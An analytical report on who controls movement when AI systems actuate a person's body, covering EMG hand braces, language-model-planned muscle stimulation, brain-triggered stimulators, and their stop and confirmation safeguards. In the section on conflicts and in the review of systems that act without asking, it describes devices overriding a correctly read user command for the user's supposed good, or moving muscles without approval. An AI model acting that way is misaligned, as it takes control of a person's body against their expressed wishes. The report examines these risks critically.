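# Whose intent governs when an AI system directly actuates a human body

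## How machines move bodies and where they read intent

A growing number of medical and experimental devices move a person's muscles or limbs, or stimulate the brain, based on a computer's estimate of what that person wants or needs. Engineers call this actuation, which means producing or changing bodily movement or nerve activity with electrical current or a motor. Most of the time the estimate matches the person's wish, so the question of which one governs arises only when they differ.

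One kind of powered hand brace, or orthosis, is designed for people who have trouble opening one hand after a stroke. An armband records the electrical activity of the forearm muscles (electromyography, or EMG), and software sorts the signal into attempts to open, attempts to close, and rest. When the software labels the signal "open", a motor pulls a cable that straightens the fingers. When the label is "close", the motor lets the cable out and the wearer's own muscles curl the fingers. *ReactEMG Stroke* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the muscles that close a hand can also fire when the wearer tries to open it. If the software labels that signal "close", the cable goes slack and the hand starts to shut even though the wearer wants it open.

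According to *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025), an orthosis of this design acts on about five predictions a second, and the wearer can override a mistaken movement partway through by producing the opposite signal. But that signal passes through the same armband and classifier that produced the mistake.

Expressed intent is what a user deliberately communicates to a device, by word, button or a movement meant as a command. Inferred intent is what the device estimates the user wants, from muscle or brain signals, posture, surroundings or past behaviour. The two can be hard to separate. When someone wearing a hand brace tries to open their hand, the attempt is both the act itself and the signal for it, and the brace has to infer both.

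### Four ways of acting on the body

In electrical muscle stimulation (EMS), electrodes on the skin send impulses into a muscle, which contracts whether or not the person intends it to. Rehabilitation clinics have used EMS since the 1960s, according to Lopes's *Interactive Systems Based on Electrical Muscle Stimulation* (2018). They call it functional electrical stimulation when it restores movement lost to paralysis. Lopes instead used EMS to let computers give information and physical sensations to healthy users.

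An exoskeleton moves the body from outside, using motors or cables on a rigid frame or soft suit to push and pull on the wearer's joints. The hand brace above is a small example. A prosthesis replaces a missing limb, so its motors move an artificial part. A wrong movement by a prosthesis can drop a cup or buckle an artificial knee, but it doesn't bend a living joint the wrong way.

Closed-loop neurostimulators change nerve activity directly, measuring the body and adjusting their own output without a new command. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) delivers current through electrodes implanted in the brain, and adaptive DBS changes that current in response to recorded signals. There may be no movement for the patient to watch, which makes an unwanted change harder to notice and refuse.

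Force matters as well as mechanism. Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026) observe in *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* that it ranges from nudges that leave the decision with the user to interventions that are nearly impossible to resist in the moment.

### Where the estimate comes from

Speech and buttons are the most direct sources of intent, and users can easily withhold them, but they arrive late because the user has to decide and then speak or press. *Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2025) describes a muscle-stimulation system that transcribes speech after the wake-up word "EMS". Such a system can mishear a command, or the command can be vague. If a user holds a pill bottle and says only "EMS, help me", the software has to infer both the object and the goal, so even an expressed command can involve a good deal of inference.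 *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (2026) notes that an exoskeleton that takes instructions in ordinary language may execute a command correctly without sparing the wearer's muscles or feeling like assistance.

The next source of intent is whatever movement the user still has. Most soft suits detect intent mechanically, and almost all leg suits do so by detecting events in the walking cycle. This signal exists only once the body has begun to move, so it always lags, but *Soft robotic suits* (2021) rates these measurements as robust and repeatable. Some stroke patients do better when the device reads a movement from another part of the body. In *User-Driven Functional Movement Training with a Wearable Hand Robot after Stroke* (2019), EMG control worked for only a subset of patients, and the researchers added a control based on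 moving the shoulder on the unaffected side, which does not depend on how the stroke has changed the weak arm. The shoulder movement is a command the patient can withhold, whereas someone walking in a leg suit can withhold the walking signal only by stopping.

EMG signals appear before visible movement, but their measured error rate depends heavily on the scoring method. In *ReactEMG*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a model on people absent from its training data and found that it chose the right label (open, close or relax) at 89% of moments. It got only 52% right when they scored each change of intent as a single event. A change counted as correct only if the new label appeared within a short window around it, typically one second long, and then held without error until the next change. The stricter figure is the relevant one for control, because a momentary wrong label barely lowers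 the average but can still jerk a motor.

With the three stroke survivors in the later study, the best versions of the model correctly read 78% of moments and 61% of changes after training on each person's own recordings. Without that training, the same model correctly read 13% of changes. The 61% does not show that stroke signals are easier to read, because these recordings contained only changes between rest and one other action. Estimates also tend to be worse for people with more severe impairment, who most need the device. *Deep Neural Networks for Learning Intent from sEMG Signals* (2026) cites a 2010 experiment with 20 survivors and six hand movements, in which accuracy averaged 71.3% for moderate impairment and 37.9% for severe. The paper's own larger network, with data from 48 patients, read all five fingers correctly at once 59% of the time.

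A healthy user can withhold a muscle signal by relaxing, but a spastic muscle may be active regardless. Even successful relaxation may not stop the device. The controller in *Multimodal Sensing and Interaction for a Robotic Hand Orthosis* (2018) keeps sending the previous command when it classifies the signal as "relaxed". This presumably spares the wearer from straining throughout a long grasp, but it also means that relaxing does not count as a refusal.

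Brain signals are the earliest of the body's own signals. The readiness potential, a slow voltage shift over the motor areas measurable with scalp electrodes (EEG), may begin more than a second before a person spontaneously starts to move. It is hard to detect in a single instance. In *Sense of Agency in Closed-loop Muscle Stimulation*, Gehrke, Terfurth and Gramann (2024) distinguished the moments before a finger tap from idle moments with an average F1 score of 0.7, where 1 would mean no missed movements and no false alarms.

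Intent is hardest to withhold from a device that reads brain activity, since nobody learns to prepare a movement without the brain activity that goes with it. The best evidence comes from speech, where no limb moves. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports on four people with electrodes in the motor cortex. Two of them counted coloured shapes without being told to count in words, and the numbers the software decoded rose as they counted, so it had picked up some private speech. Decoding was still error-prone. Even for sentences that participants imagined on request, the software got between 26% and 54% of words wrong with a large vocabulary. The team also tried a lock that opens only when the user imagines a keyword, and with one participant it worked correctly in 98.75% of tests. The keyword acts like a button,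 letting the user express an intent that the software would otherwise infer. One error in eighty uses may be tolerable for text, but it would be a lot for a device that moves an arm. Ienca (2026), in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, supports authorization based on intent for this kind of decoding, and wants different rules, about purpose and proportion, for software that infers a person's traits or risks from brain data.

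The least direct source of intent is the scene in front of the user. In *Non-invasive Cognitive-level Human Interfacing for the Robotic Restoration of Reaching & Grasping* (2021), a camera and an eye tracker identify the object a person is looking at, software infers whether the person means to take it, and a robot arm and a powered glove then move the person's own arm and hand. People can look at a cup well before they move a muscle to reach for it, and tracking their gaze requires neither surgery nor a working hand. But people look at many things they don't want to pick up, and they can't stop looking at things without closing their eyes. The scene shows what a person could do, but the system still has to guess whether they want to do it.

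### Three different conflicts

When device and user disagree, one of three things has usually happened.

The device may have misread the user, as the hand brace did. In that case, its estimate of the user's intent was wrong from the start, and better sensors or more training data would make such errors rarer.

A user can also change their mind after the software has correctly estimated their intent. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes a test of how late a person can still cancel a movement, in which ten people each played against a computer. They won a point by pressing a floor button while a light was green and lost one by pressing after it had turned red. The computer tried to detect the readiness potential and turn the light red before the person pressed the button. When the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the leg muscle became active, people hardly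 ever moved. When it turned red later, they began to move anyway, though they could sometimes stop before reaching the button. *Probing for Intentions* compares this figure with an earlier estimate of 130 milliseconds before the action.

The limit also varies from one attempt to the next, and a device may be unable to detect whether a given user has passed it. The Berlin group therefore advises against triggering any critical action from such signals, because the faster response removes the user's chance to reconsider. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* notes that muscle activity can also precede a cancelled movement. In experiments where people must stop on a signal, a muscle sometimes starts to activate and the person still halts before any visible movement. A device that acts on the first sign of EMG activity may complete a movement that the user was cancelling.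 A later trigger or a faster stop helps with this conflict, but greater accuracy does not.

In the remaining conflict, the device reads the user's command correctly but overrules it for the user's supposed good. A person in an exoskeleton may ask for a quick step that the balance software rates as a likely fall, or a patient may turn the stimulation up while the controller holds it down. Better decoding cannot settle whether the device should overrule the user, because the dispute is about authority. An override is also easy to disguise, since a refused command and a missed one can look the same to the user.

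### Feeling in control and being in control

Researchers often judge these devices by the user's sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an action. *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency* sets out a common account in which this sense has two levels. The first is a background feeling during movement, based on motor commands and the sensations that return from the limb. The second is a considered judgement, "I did that", which also draws on beliefs and context.

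Ratings measure the judgement by asking people, after the event, to say on a scale how far they felt in control or caused the outcome. The method is cheap and easy to understand, but *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that answers may follow what participants think the experimenter expects.

Intentional binding is meant to measure the sense of agency without asking people about it. When a voluntary act has a clear effect, such as a tone, people perceive the two as closer together in time than they were, whereas with involuntary movements they perceive the gap as longer than it was. Experimenters ask people either to estimate the interval or to report the position of a clock hand at each event. Researchers disagree about what the shortening measures. *Forced Yet Free* (2026), a paper on magicians who steer their audience's choices, cites work with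 titles such as "Intentional binding is unrelated to action intention", and another that attributes the effect to causation. *Interplay of Agency and Ownership* reports binding with an artificial hand and when another agent acted in a matching way, although the control condition there differed slightly, which leaves room for other explanations.

Whether a user is in control depends on whether a different command, or a refusal, would have changed the movement. People can feel control without having it. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) recall an experiment in which a participant in a smock kept their arms at their sides while someone behind them reached through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the stranger's arms, particularly when they heard each movement announced beforehand, even though they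 could not have stopped any of the movements.

In two experiments, Didion and colleagues had people give instructions to a computer that then acted for them. The binding measure showed a feeling of agency over the computer's first action but none over the final outcome, even though their instruction had triggered it. When the outcome was meaningful and the instruction specific, people still judged that they had caused it, so the two measures gave different results for the same event. For a device that moves the body, a good agency score may mean only that the movement came when the user expected it and went where they expected, and it is not evidence that the stop command works.

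### How long everything takes

A fraction of a second often determines whether a user can stop a movement. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton measured simple reaction time, the shortest time a person needs to respond to a signal, at under 190 milliseconds in young people. Modern figures are longer, partly because computers add delays of their own, according to *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015). In *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action*, people took about 265 milliseconds from seeing an arrow to pressing a key. *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue* gives 200 to 600 milliseconds as the range of reported averages. A quarter of a second is a reasonable estimate for someone waiting for the signal, but a person will probably need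 longer if their arm moves unexpectedly.

*Utilization of Classification Learning Algorithms for Upper-Body Non-Cyclic Motion Prediction* puts the gap between a muscle's electrical activity and visible motion at roughly 50 to 200 milliseconds, which is how far ahead a device can detect a movement by reading EMG. Electrical stimulation produces force much faster than voluntary effort because it bypasses the brain. *Detection of the electromechanical delay and its components during voluntary isometric contraction* cites 8.5 milliseconds from activation to force under strong nerve stimulation, compared with 125 in a voluntary contraction. In principle, a stimulator that fires at the first sign of EMG can produce force in a limb before the user's own effort does, and well before the user could react to the stimulation.

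The hand brace is slower, but its wearer still struggles to keep up. It makes five predictions a second, so at least one more follows a wrong prediction before the wearer can respond. Designers can make predictions steadier by having the device wait for more signal. Wang and colleagues needed an extra quarter of a second of signal to raise the share of changes predicted correctly from 36% to 52%. With that wait, an objection takes about half a second to register. People also tend to compensate for such delays by trying other inputs, which can make the device unstable.

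Planning a movement with a language model takes much longer. The muscle-stimulation system of Ho and colleagues took 23.6 seconds on average, nearly ninety times an ordinary reaction time, because it called OpenAI's GPT-4.1, by now an old model, three times. A simpler version with one call took 7.2 seconds. During the longer delay, the user may have shifted their grip or put down what they were holding, and a stop command that had to pass through the model would take effect long after the movement was over.

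## A language model that plans muscle stimulation

The system with the 23.6-second delay comes from Pedro Lopes's laboratory at the University of Chicago. Earlier stimulators could produce only movements that someone had programmed in advance. Affordance++, which Lopes and colleagues built in 2015, held six fixed sequences. One made the user shake a spray can before painting, and would have done the same with a can of cooking oil. Ho and colleagues instead have GPT-4.1 write a new sequence for each request. The device is far more flexible as a result, but any check has to happen while the user is wearing the electrodes, because no engineer has seen the movement before the user's arm makes it.

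### From a spoken request to a moving arm

One example is a traveller in Germany who wants to air a room. The room has a tilt-turn window, which opens from the side when the handle is turned sideways and tilts open at the top when the handle is turned straight up. She wears glasses with a camera and a microphone, and a Teslasuit, a body suit with motion sensors and 80 stimulation channels. She puts her hand on the handle and says, "EMS, help me open this window for ventilation."

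GPT-4.1 receives the transcribed request, a picture from the glasses and her location, and writes a short tutorial on opening the window. Without the location, it wrote instructions for a more common type of window. Separate software identifies which hand is holding an object, since language models tend to default to the right hand.

A second call to GPT-4.1 breaks the tutorial into movements. This step requires a description of her posture, so a set of rules turns readings from the suit and camera into phrases such as "palm up". In a third call, the model matches each movement to entries in a library of stimulations that the hardware can deliver. Each user's earlier calibration sets the strength of the current.

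A rule-based program, not a language model, then compares each stimulation with a table of joint limits and the joint's present angle. It blocks movements that the joint cannot make, or passes part of the movement to the next joint towards the torso. If a plan requires 45 degrees of movement at a wrist that has only 14 left, the elbow supplies the other 31. With the window, GPT-4.1 correctly worked out that the handle needed half a turn, but then proposed rotating the wrist by 180 degrees, which is impossible. The program spread the turn over the elbow and shoulder.

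The system now announces, "I will move fingers and arm," and waits. When she answers "EMS, continue", the current closes her fingers around the handle, turns her wrist and lifts her upper arm to raise the handle, and bends her elbow to pull. After each movement the system takes another photograph, and the model picks the next step from its list. It can skip a step she has already done herself, or repeat one up to five times.

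The joint limits keep the plan within what a body can do, but they don't account for what the user wants. A plan that turned the handle sideways and swung the whole window open could pass all these checks.

### Where the user can refuse

The wearer can refuse or limit the stimulation in six ways. Most of them require either a voice or a working limb.

| Safeguard | How the user refuses | User who cannot speak | User who cannot move the limb |
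|---|---|---|---|
| Wake word | Says nothing | Works, but the user cannot ask for help either | Works |
| Confirmation | Withholds "EMS, continue" | Works, because silence counts as no | Works |
| "EMS stop" or "EMS pause" | Says the words | Fails | Works |
| Moving against the stimulation | Moves the joint the other way | Works | Fails |
| Halt after three seconds without movement | Holds the joint still | Works | Fails if the current can move the limb |
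| Intensity modes ("actuate", "nudge", "tactile") | Asks for a weaker mode | Fails, unless someone sets the mode beforehand | Works, but "tactile" gives no physical help |

Ho and colleagues run the voice controls in a separate process, so the spoken command "EMS stop" does not have to wait for the slow planning software. They do not report how long the current takes to stop after the command.

A user can stop the system without words by moving against the stimulation. If sensors detect a joint moving in the opposite direction to the one planned, the whole interaction stops. A collision can trigger the same stop. But moving against the stimulation requires the user to overpower a muscle contraction, which in "actuate" mode is at the highest intensity set during calibration. A person with weak muscles may be unable to overpower it.

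Holding still is a weaker way to refuse. The system waits three seconds, about twelve times an ordinary reaction time, before it stops stimulating a joint that isn't moving. What happens next depends on the completion mode the user chose earlier. In "full" mode all stimulation ends, but in "partial" mode the system apparently moves on to the next stimulation, so a user who braces against an unwanted movement would get three seconds of current and then a different movement. The sensors also cannot distinguish a resisting user from a stuck handle or a badly placed electrode.

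The three intensity modes differ in how much effort it takes to refuse a movement. "Nudge" uses a medium current, and "tactile" stays below the level at which a muscle contracts involuntarily. In tactile mode the user feels a tingle that suggests a movement but has to make the movement themselves, so refusing takes no effort. That suits a healthy person learning to use a window, but it doesn't help someone whose arm is paralysed.

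Disabilities can also combine. A person who can move but not speak can still refuse in both physical ways, but needs a helper to start the system or confirm a plan. The helper then says "continue" for the wearer, and Ho and colleagues describe no check on whose voice the microphone picks up. A person who can neither speak nor move cannot stop a movement once it has begun. If the current bends their arm as planned, the sensor readings are the same as they would be for a willing user.

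Brain signals might fill that gap. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) starts from people with conditions such as ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, who may have clear preferences but no way to put them into words. Its software revises a chatbot's answer when it detects signs of dissatisfaction in scalp recordings. MIT CSAIL describes a 2020 experiment in which a person could stop a robot in a mock drilling task just by noticing its mistake. In the chatbot system, however, an answer goes out unchanged unless the software detects dissatisfaction, so a muscle stimulator built the same way would proceed as if the person had consented whenever it missed a signal.

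A button would be simpler for anyone who can press one. Mueller and colleagues want users to be able to take back full control immediately in an emergency, for instance through a dedicated control, and to discover easily that they can. The Chicago paper lists no such button, and a wearer might never guess that pushing back counts as a command unless told. The suit's maker, Teslasuit, does recommend one. Its *Safety* page, which covers a different software framework from the one used in Chicago, describes a switch that stops all muscle stimulation within about 10 milliseconds, whatever the application is doing. But the switch is for an operator, who must watch the wearer throughout the session. The framework also does not limit the strength of stimulation, leaving application developers to set sensible upper bounds.

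### What a "yes" covers

Asking the user before moving her body deals with two of the conflicts described earlier. If the software has misread her request, she can catch the mistake before it stimulates a muscle. If she changed her mind while the system was planning, she can choose not to answer. The long delay makes asking more useful here than in a fast device.

How much it protects the user depends on how specific the system's summary of its plan is. "I will move fingers and arm" would also describe a plan that turned the window handle the wrong way. Some summaries are more specific. When a first attempt at opening a pill bottle failed, the system offered to "push fingers and turn wrist", which the user could compare with what she knew about the cap.

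This is more serious when the request is vague. In one of the paper's examples, a cleat locks a cyclist's shoe to the pedal. When the request was only "EMS help me" and the camera showed the handlebar, the system generated instructions to brake. When the request mentioned the cleat, it generated instructions for the correct ankle twist. A rider told only that her hand was about to move would not know that the bicycle was about to brake, so she would need to hear the purpose of the movement as well as the body part.

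The user's answer also covers more than the next movement. Ho and colleagues describe the user confirming a plan once, after which the system carries it out, choosing and repeating steps based on new photographs. To open the pill bottle, it repeated a cycle of gripping, turning, releasing and turning back until the camera showed the cap off or the user objected. She had explicitly agreed to the first cycle, but the later ones relied on an inference that she still wanted to continue. If she asks for a different approach, the system makes a new plan and waits for her to confirm it.

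The system can also preview a plan through the electrodes, with either a very weak movement or a tingle that moves nothing. The user could learn more from this than from a spoken list of body parts, because she would feel which way her arm is going to turn. However, the weak movement slightly moves her body before she has agreed to be moved, a problem the tingle avoids.

### How close the plans come to an expert's

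The user has to catch more mistakes when the plans are worse. Ho and colleagues measured the quality of the plans on 12 tasks, including ones that involved the window, a pill bottle, a mitre saw and a golf club. Three of the researchers, with 23 years of combined experience in muscle stimulation, spent about 20 hours writing the shortest sequence that would convey each task and checking it with real stimulation. The team then scored how much they would have to change each generated sequence to match the expert one.

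A missing instruction added 6 points to the error score, and an extra one added 1. The wrong side of the body or the wrong joint added 2 each, the wrong direction of movement added 1, and exceeding a joint limit added 2. The full system averaged 15.4, and GPT-4.1 on its own averaged 45.6. The system's average rose to 24.6 without body pose, to 28.4 without the picture, location and specific request, and to 30.8 without joint limits and related knowledge. Only versions without joint limits produced movements that exceeded them.

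Much of the full system's advantage depends on how the changes are weighted. When every change counts equally, the full system averages 10 changes, the reduced versions 11 to 13, and the bare model 19. Ten is a lot, because the expert sequences average fewer than eight stimulations. Some of the changes may be harmless, since people can open the same window with different movements. The paper describes the bare model's input in two ways, as only the words "help me" in one place and as the same inputs the full system gets in another. If the first description is right, the vaguer request explains part of the bare model's poor score.

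The weights make sense for a device that teaches people how to do things, because an omitted step leaves the lesson incomplete, while an extra gesture may do no harm. But they seem backwards for the question of who controls the arm. If the system omits a movement, the user can still make it herself. An extra movement may be a false actuation, meaning one the user did not want, yet the weights penalize it a sixth as heavily as an omission.

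### Twelve people and five deliberate errors

In a second study, Ho and colleagues looked at how people respond when the plan is wrong. Twelve people with an average age of 25 each tried six tasks. For the window, the first instructions they felt were correct. For the other five tasks the researchers planted an error:

- With the pill bottle, the system left out the push that releases the cap.
- With a magnetic sweeper for picking up nails, it pulled the release lever too early.
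- With a disposable camera, it added arm movements that had nothing to do with taking a picture.
- With an avocado tool, it turned the neck instead of the hand.
- With a spray can, it shook the hand that was not holding the can.

Participants spoke their thoughts aloud and could ask the system to repeat a step, slow down or think again. If they asked it to think again, they got the correct instructions.

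Participants completed 92% of the 72 trials, and 90% of the 60 that began with an error. All 12 opened the window. In 28% of the successes after an error, participants did not prompt the system again. One person felt the shaking in the wrong hand and moved it to the other. In about two-thirds of the trials, participants noticed that something was wrong and asked for another attempt. Only one of the six failures the researchers counted was a failure to do the task, which involved the pill bottle. In the other five, participants painted with the spray can but never reported understanding that they should shake it.

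These are good results for recovery from a bad lesson. But the study had no group that worked without stimulation, so some people who succeeded despite the error might have worked out the camera or the sweeper on their own. The second set of instructions was also correct by design, while in ordinary use "think again" could produce another mistake.

The study provides much less evidence about refusal. The researchers generated every sequence in advance so that nobody had to wait for a plan, and an experimenter listened to the participants and triggered the stored sequences to keep speech-recognition errors out of the results. The researchers also switched off the spoken summary and confirmation, because they wanted to see how people reacted to stimulation alone. This left the main safeguard against a bad plan untested, and participants felt each planted error in their muscles before they could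 reject it.

The study gives little evidence about the other stops either. Ho and colleagues list electrodes, smart glasses and a medical stimulator as the equipment but don't mention the motion-sensing suit, so the stop that depends on detecting resistance was presumably not running. They write that participants could say "EMS stop" when they detected errors. They report average uses per person for "repeat" (15.3) and "slow down" (2.6), but not how often anyone said "stop" or how quickly the current ended. The stimulation ran in the strongest mode, but pulling the wrong lever on a nail sweeper does no harm, so participants could safely let a mistake play out, which they could not do on a moving bicycle.

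### Finding a reason for a meaningless movement

Four of the 12 participants found a purpose in movements that the researchers had meant as errors. One participant, whose elbow the stimulation bent needlessly during the camera task, took the movement as a prompt to look through the viewfinder. Another thought it might be for "checking something". A third decided that the system wanted them to put the camera down and pick it up again.

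Most of the safeguards depend on the user objecting, but a user who has thought of a reason for an unwanted movement has no cause to say "stop". The user also guesses the system's goal and adjusts their own behaviour to fit it, whereas usually the system infers the user's goal. To an observer, and perhaps to the user, a wrong movement can then look like one the user agreed to.

This deference may have milder explanations. The researchers had told participants to let the stimulation guide them and to think aloud, which invites people to explain whatever happens. Participants in an experiment can also reasonably assume that an instruction has a point. Others were willing to disagree with the system. One repeated a suspicious step in the camera task, said that it made no sense and asked the system to think again. Another said that the body's intuitions help people notice errors right away. Four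 people out of 12 are too few to show how common such deference is, and the study was not designed to measure it.

The result suggests that a lack of objection is poor evidence of consent when the user believes the machine knows more than they do. This system is for people in that position, who ask for help because they don't know how an object works. A confirmation that named the goal would give them something to check, since most people know whether they want to brake even if they don't know how the window opens.

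### Systems that do not ask first

The Chicago system is still a laboratory device. In the University of Chicago's *When AI Meets Muscle*, Lopes compares it to a superhero suit and says it is not yet something to wear in everyday life. Six people built a much simpler system, Human Operator, in 48 hours at MIT Hard Mode, a 2026 hackathon, where it won the prize for learning tools. *What if AI could move your hand?* (Min, 2026) describes demonstrations in which Human Operator makes the wearer wave, play notes on a piano and form an "OK" sign.

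In Human Operator's *We gave AI a body*, the wearer says "Hey Operator" and makes a request. A head-mounted camera captures the scene, and Anthropic's Claude, a language model that can also interpret images, chooses a movement. A small microcontroller then switches relays that send current to electrodes for the fingers and wrist. The description shows no step where the wearer approves Claude's plan before the relays switch.

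The project's code repository, danielkaijzer's *Human Operator*, adds a manual tool for adjusting the strength, frequency and pulse width of the current. Its instructions do not mention confirmation, a spoken stop command, joint limits or detection of resistance. The code may still include these functions, but a wearer would not learn of them from the instructions. The builders credit Lopes's laboratory with inspiring their work, particularly on where to place electrodes, but their description does not include the laboratory's confirmation step.

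What counts as a request is also less clear in this system. The repository describes the wake phrase but also says that physical interaction in the camera's view triggers commands. In a separate demonstration, the system detects a ball and triggers a movement to avoid it. The scene itself appears to be the trigger in that case, and asking first would not work because the ball would arrive before the wearer could answer.

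The hardware limits the danger somewhat. The electrodes control only a few fingers and the wrist, so the model cannot turn the wearer's neck, and a healthy wearer has a free hand to pull off the pads. On the *Human Operator* press page, He, Danry and colleagues call the system a prototype and warn that muscle stimulation can be dangerous without calibration, caution and informed consent. According to SourcePulse's *Human-Operator*, a summary of the repository, full stimulation now stays off until someone deliberately enables it, and the instructions call for supervision and conservative settings. All of these precautions apply before the session starts, so they give the wearer no say over a particular movement that Claude has just chosen.

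The prototype was built in a weekend, so comparing it with a research system is unfair. One of its builders, in an account also called *Human Operator*, describes it as a provocation meant to start a discussion about agency and control. Still, the prototype shows that connecting a language model to someone's muscles is the easy part. Nearly everything that lets a user of the Chicago system refuse takes additional work, and a device can give an impressive demonstration without it.

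Designers can also deliberately choose not to ask for the user's approval. *Hand by Hand* (Xiang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a trainer for simulated flight that uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The system monitors the aircraft's speed, position and attitude. When the flight starts to go wrong, it sends current into the learner's forearm to push the control stick towards a correction, while a voice names the relevant instrument. The learner does not approve each push, but the stimulation is designed as a suggestion, which they can and may resist by moving the stick the other way.

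In a test on recorded flight data, the model's output met the researchers' criteria 93.2% of the time. The researchers then compared training with and without the device in 36 beginners. Although the paper's abstract reports significantly shorter completion times, its results show no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.22). Participants generally liked the guidance but wanted more accurate directions to avoid overcorrection, and some thought the guidance could restrict a more experienced pilot.

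Such a correction is useful only while the error is still happening, and a pilot who had to say "continue" each time would often be too late. Xiang and colleagues accept that their system's seconds-long delay already rules out urgent manoeuvres. A faster device needs another sign that the user agrees, and one candidate is the first electrical activity in the user's own muscle. Tanaka (2026) presented a system in which this activity triggers the stimulation.

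## Muscle stimulation timed before or after the user's decision

A muscle stimulator can make people react faster than they could on their own, which might help them catch a falling object or press a key in time. Asking for permission would take longer than the stimulation saves, so the device needs another way to time the current, and researchers have tried at least three. *Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) started the current at a set time after a target appeared, before the user would have moved. Gehrke and colleagues used the brain activity that precedes a voluntary tap. *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used the first electrical activity in the muscle.

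| Design | What starts the current | If the user decides not to move | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptive Action | A timer, 160 milliseconds after the target appears | The current moves the finger anyway | About 80 milliseconds |
| Brain-triggered design | A slow change in scalp recordings (EEG) | No current, unless the software raises a false alarm or the user had begun to prepare a movement | Unknown |
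| Myo-Action | The first activity in the muscle | No current, unless the sensor misfires or the muscle had begun to contract | About 23 milliseconds |

### A timer set to the user's reaction time

Kasahara and colleagues tested how early they could move a person's finger while the person still felt responsible for the movement. Twelve people each completed 50 trials, tapping a target on a touchscreen as fast as they could once it appeared. In every trial, an electrical pulse to the forearm bent the ring finger at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. Participants then rated the tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

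When the pulse came within 10 milliseconds of the target's appearance, the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds after the target, the rating was 6.81, but by then people were tapping anyway and the pulse saved no time. To describe what happened in between, the researchers fitted a curve that relates the sense of agency, *A*, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the time gained, *g*, in milliseconds:

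*A* = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017 × (*g* − 77.6)))

The curve puts agency at about 0.8 when the stimulation saves no time, 0.5 when it saves 78 milliseconds and 0.2 when it saves 160. Kasahara and colleagues chose a gain of 80 milliseconds as their "sweet spot" because it gives equal weight to speed and agency. The phrase "without compromising agency" in the paper's subtitle is too strong, because agency has already fallen from about 0.8 to about 0.5 at this setting.

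To set the timer for a person who normally taps 280 milliseconds after the target appears, the designer subtracts 80 for the intended gain in speed and 40 for the stimulator and muscle to respond, which leaves 160. The setting suits only that person and that task. Tanaka and colleagues note that in earlier work, agency fell further when people had to press a red button rather than any button, because the task took more thought and the timer had not changed.

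In a second experiment, 12 new participants received the current at 160 milliseconds under two different instructions. When they were trying to tap, they reported more agency than when the current came as soon as the target appeared, though less than when they tapped unaided and felt only a tingle. When they relaxed and let the current move the finger, their average agency rating fell to 1.1. The participants' intention changed how the movement felt but had no measurable effect on whether or when it happened, with no significant difference in reaction time between the two instructions.

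Kasahara and colleagues gave participants no choice about whether to tap, because people tend to justify a choice after making it. This made the ratings easier to interpret, but it also meant nobody in the trials with combined effort had a reason to refuse.

Later studies support the idea that timing matters. *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* also describes a timing that speeds up a pushing movement while preserving the sense of agency. Kasahara, Takada and colleagues (2021) found that people who had trained with stimulation that preserved their agency remained 8.1 milliseconds faster after the device came off. But as Tanaka (2025) points out, stimulation delayed to feel more natural still forces the user to move.

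### Reading the decision from the brain

A timer needs an event to start it, such as a target appearing. Gehrke and colleagues wanted to support movements that people make whenever they feel like it, so their software looked for the readiness potential in scalp recordings. Ten times a second, it measured how the signal at about 11 electrodes had changed over the past second. When the change resembled those recorded before the person's ordinary taps, the system sent current to the ring finger's muscle for half a second.

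The classifier's F1 score of 0.7 is the harmonic mean of precision, *P*, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, *R*, the share of real movements that the software detects. The formula is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which stays low if either one is low. If both are 0.7, the software misses 30% of movements, and 30% of its detections are false. A system that caught 90% of movements but was wrong in 43% of its detections would get the same score. The difference matters in a device that moves someone's finger, because a miss leaves the person to tap unaided, while a false detection moves the finger when they had not meant to move it.

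The score also comes from sorting selected one-second recordings, not from live use. Half of the recordings came from just before a tap, and the rest from periods when participants looked at a cross and waited for the trial to begin. During live use, the software had to distinguish people about to tap from people still waiting for the urge, which is probably harder. The researchers set the threshold to allow false alarms in 15% of the idle recordings. They could not calculate the false alarm rate during live use because they had not interrupted participants after each tap to ask whether they had meant to move.

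The analysis covered ten people, who each did 75 trials in each of three conditions. Participants first tapped of their own accord, then relaxed while the current moved their finger at times the experimenters chose, and finally tapped of their own accord with the brain-triggered system switched on. They rated their control highest when they tapped unaided, lower with the brain-triggered system, and lowest when they relaxed and the current moved their finger.

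Intentional binding, the indirect measure based on perceived time, showed no significant difference. Participants underestimated the delay between the tap and a tone by an average of 161 milliseconds when they moved themselves, 135 when the current moved them and 162 with the brain-triggered system. Gehrke and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over what intentional binding measures.

The 2024 preprint therefore reports only weak evidence that the system maintained a sense of agency. The version published in *IEEE Access* in 2025 is more positive. In its abstract, Gehrke and colleagues conclude that the system preserved more agency than passive movement, though less than voluntary movement. The abstract describes the same three conditions and gives the same F1 score. It lists intentional binding among the measures but reports no effect on it. The preprint's control ratings already showed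 the same ranking of the three conditions, so the clearer benefit appears to come from giving those ratings more emphasis, not from a new experiment.

The ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants gave one rating per block of trials, and the brain-triggered block included taps they made unaided because the software missed the signal. Those taps may have raised the block's rating relative to the passive block, which had no voluntary taps. Gehrke and colleagues suggest comparing their system with stimulation triggered by a simple rule or a sham signal, which would help show whether reading the brain adds anything.

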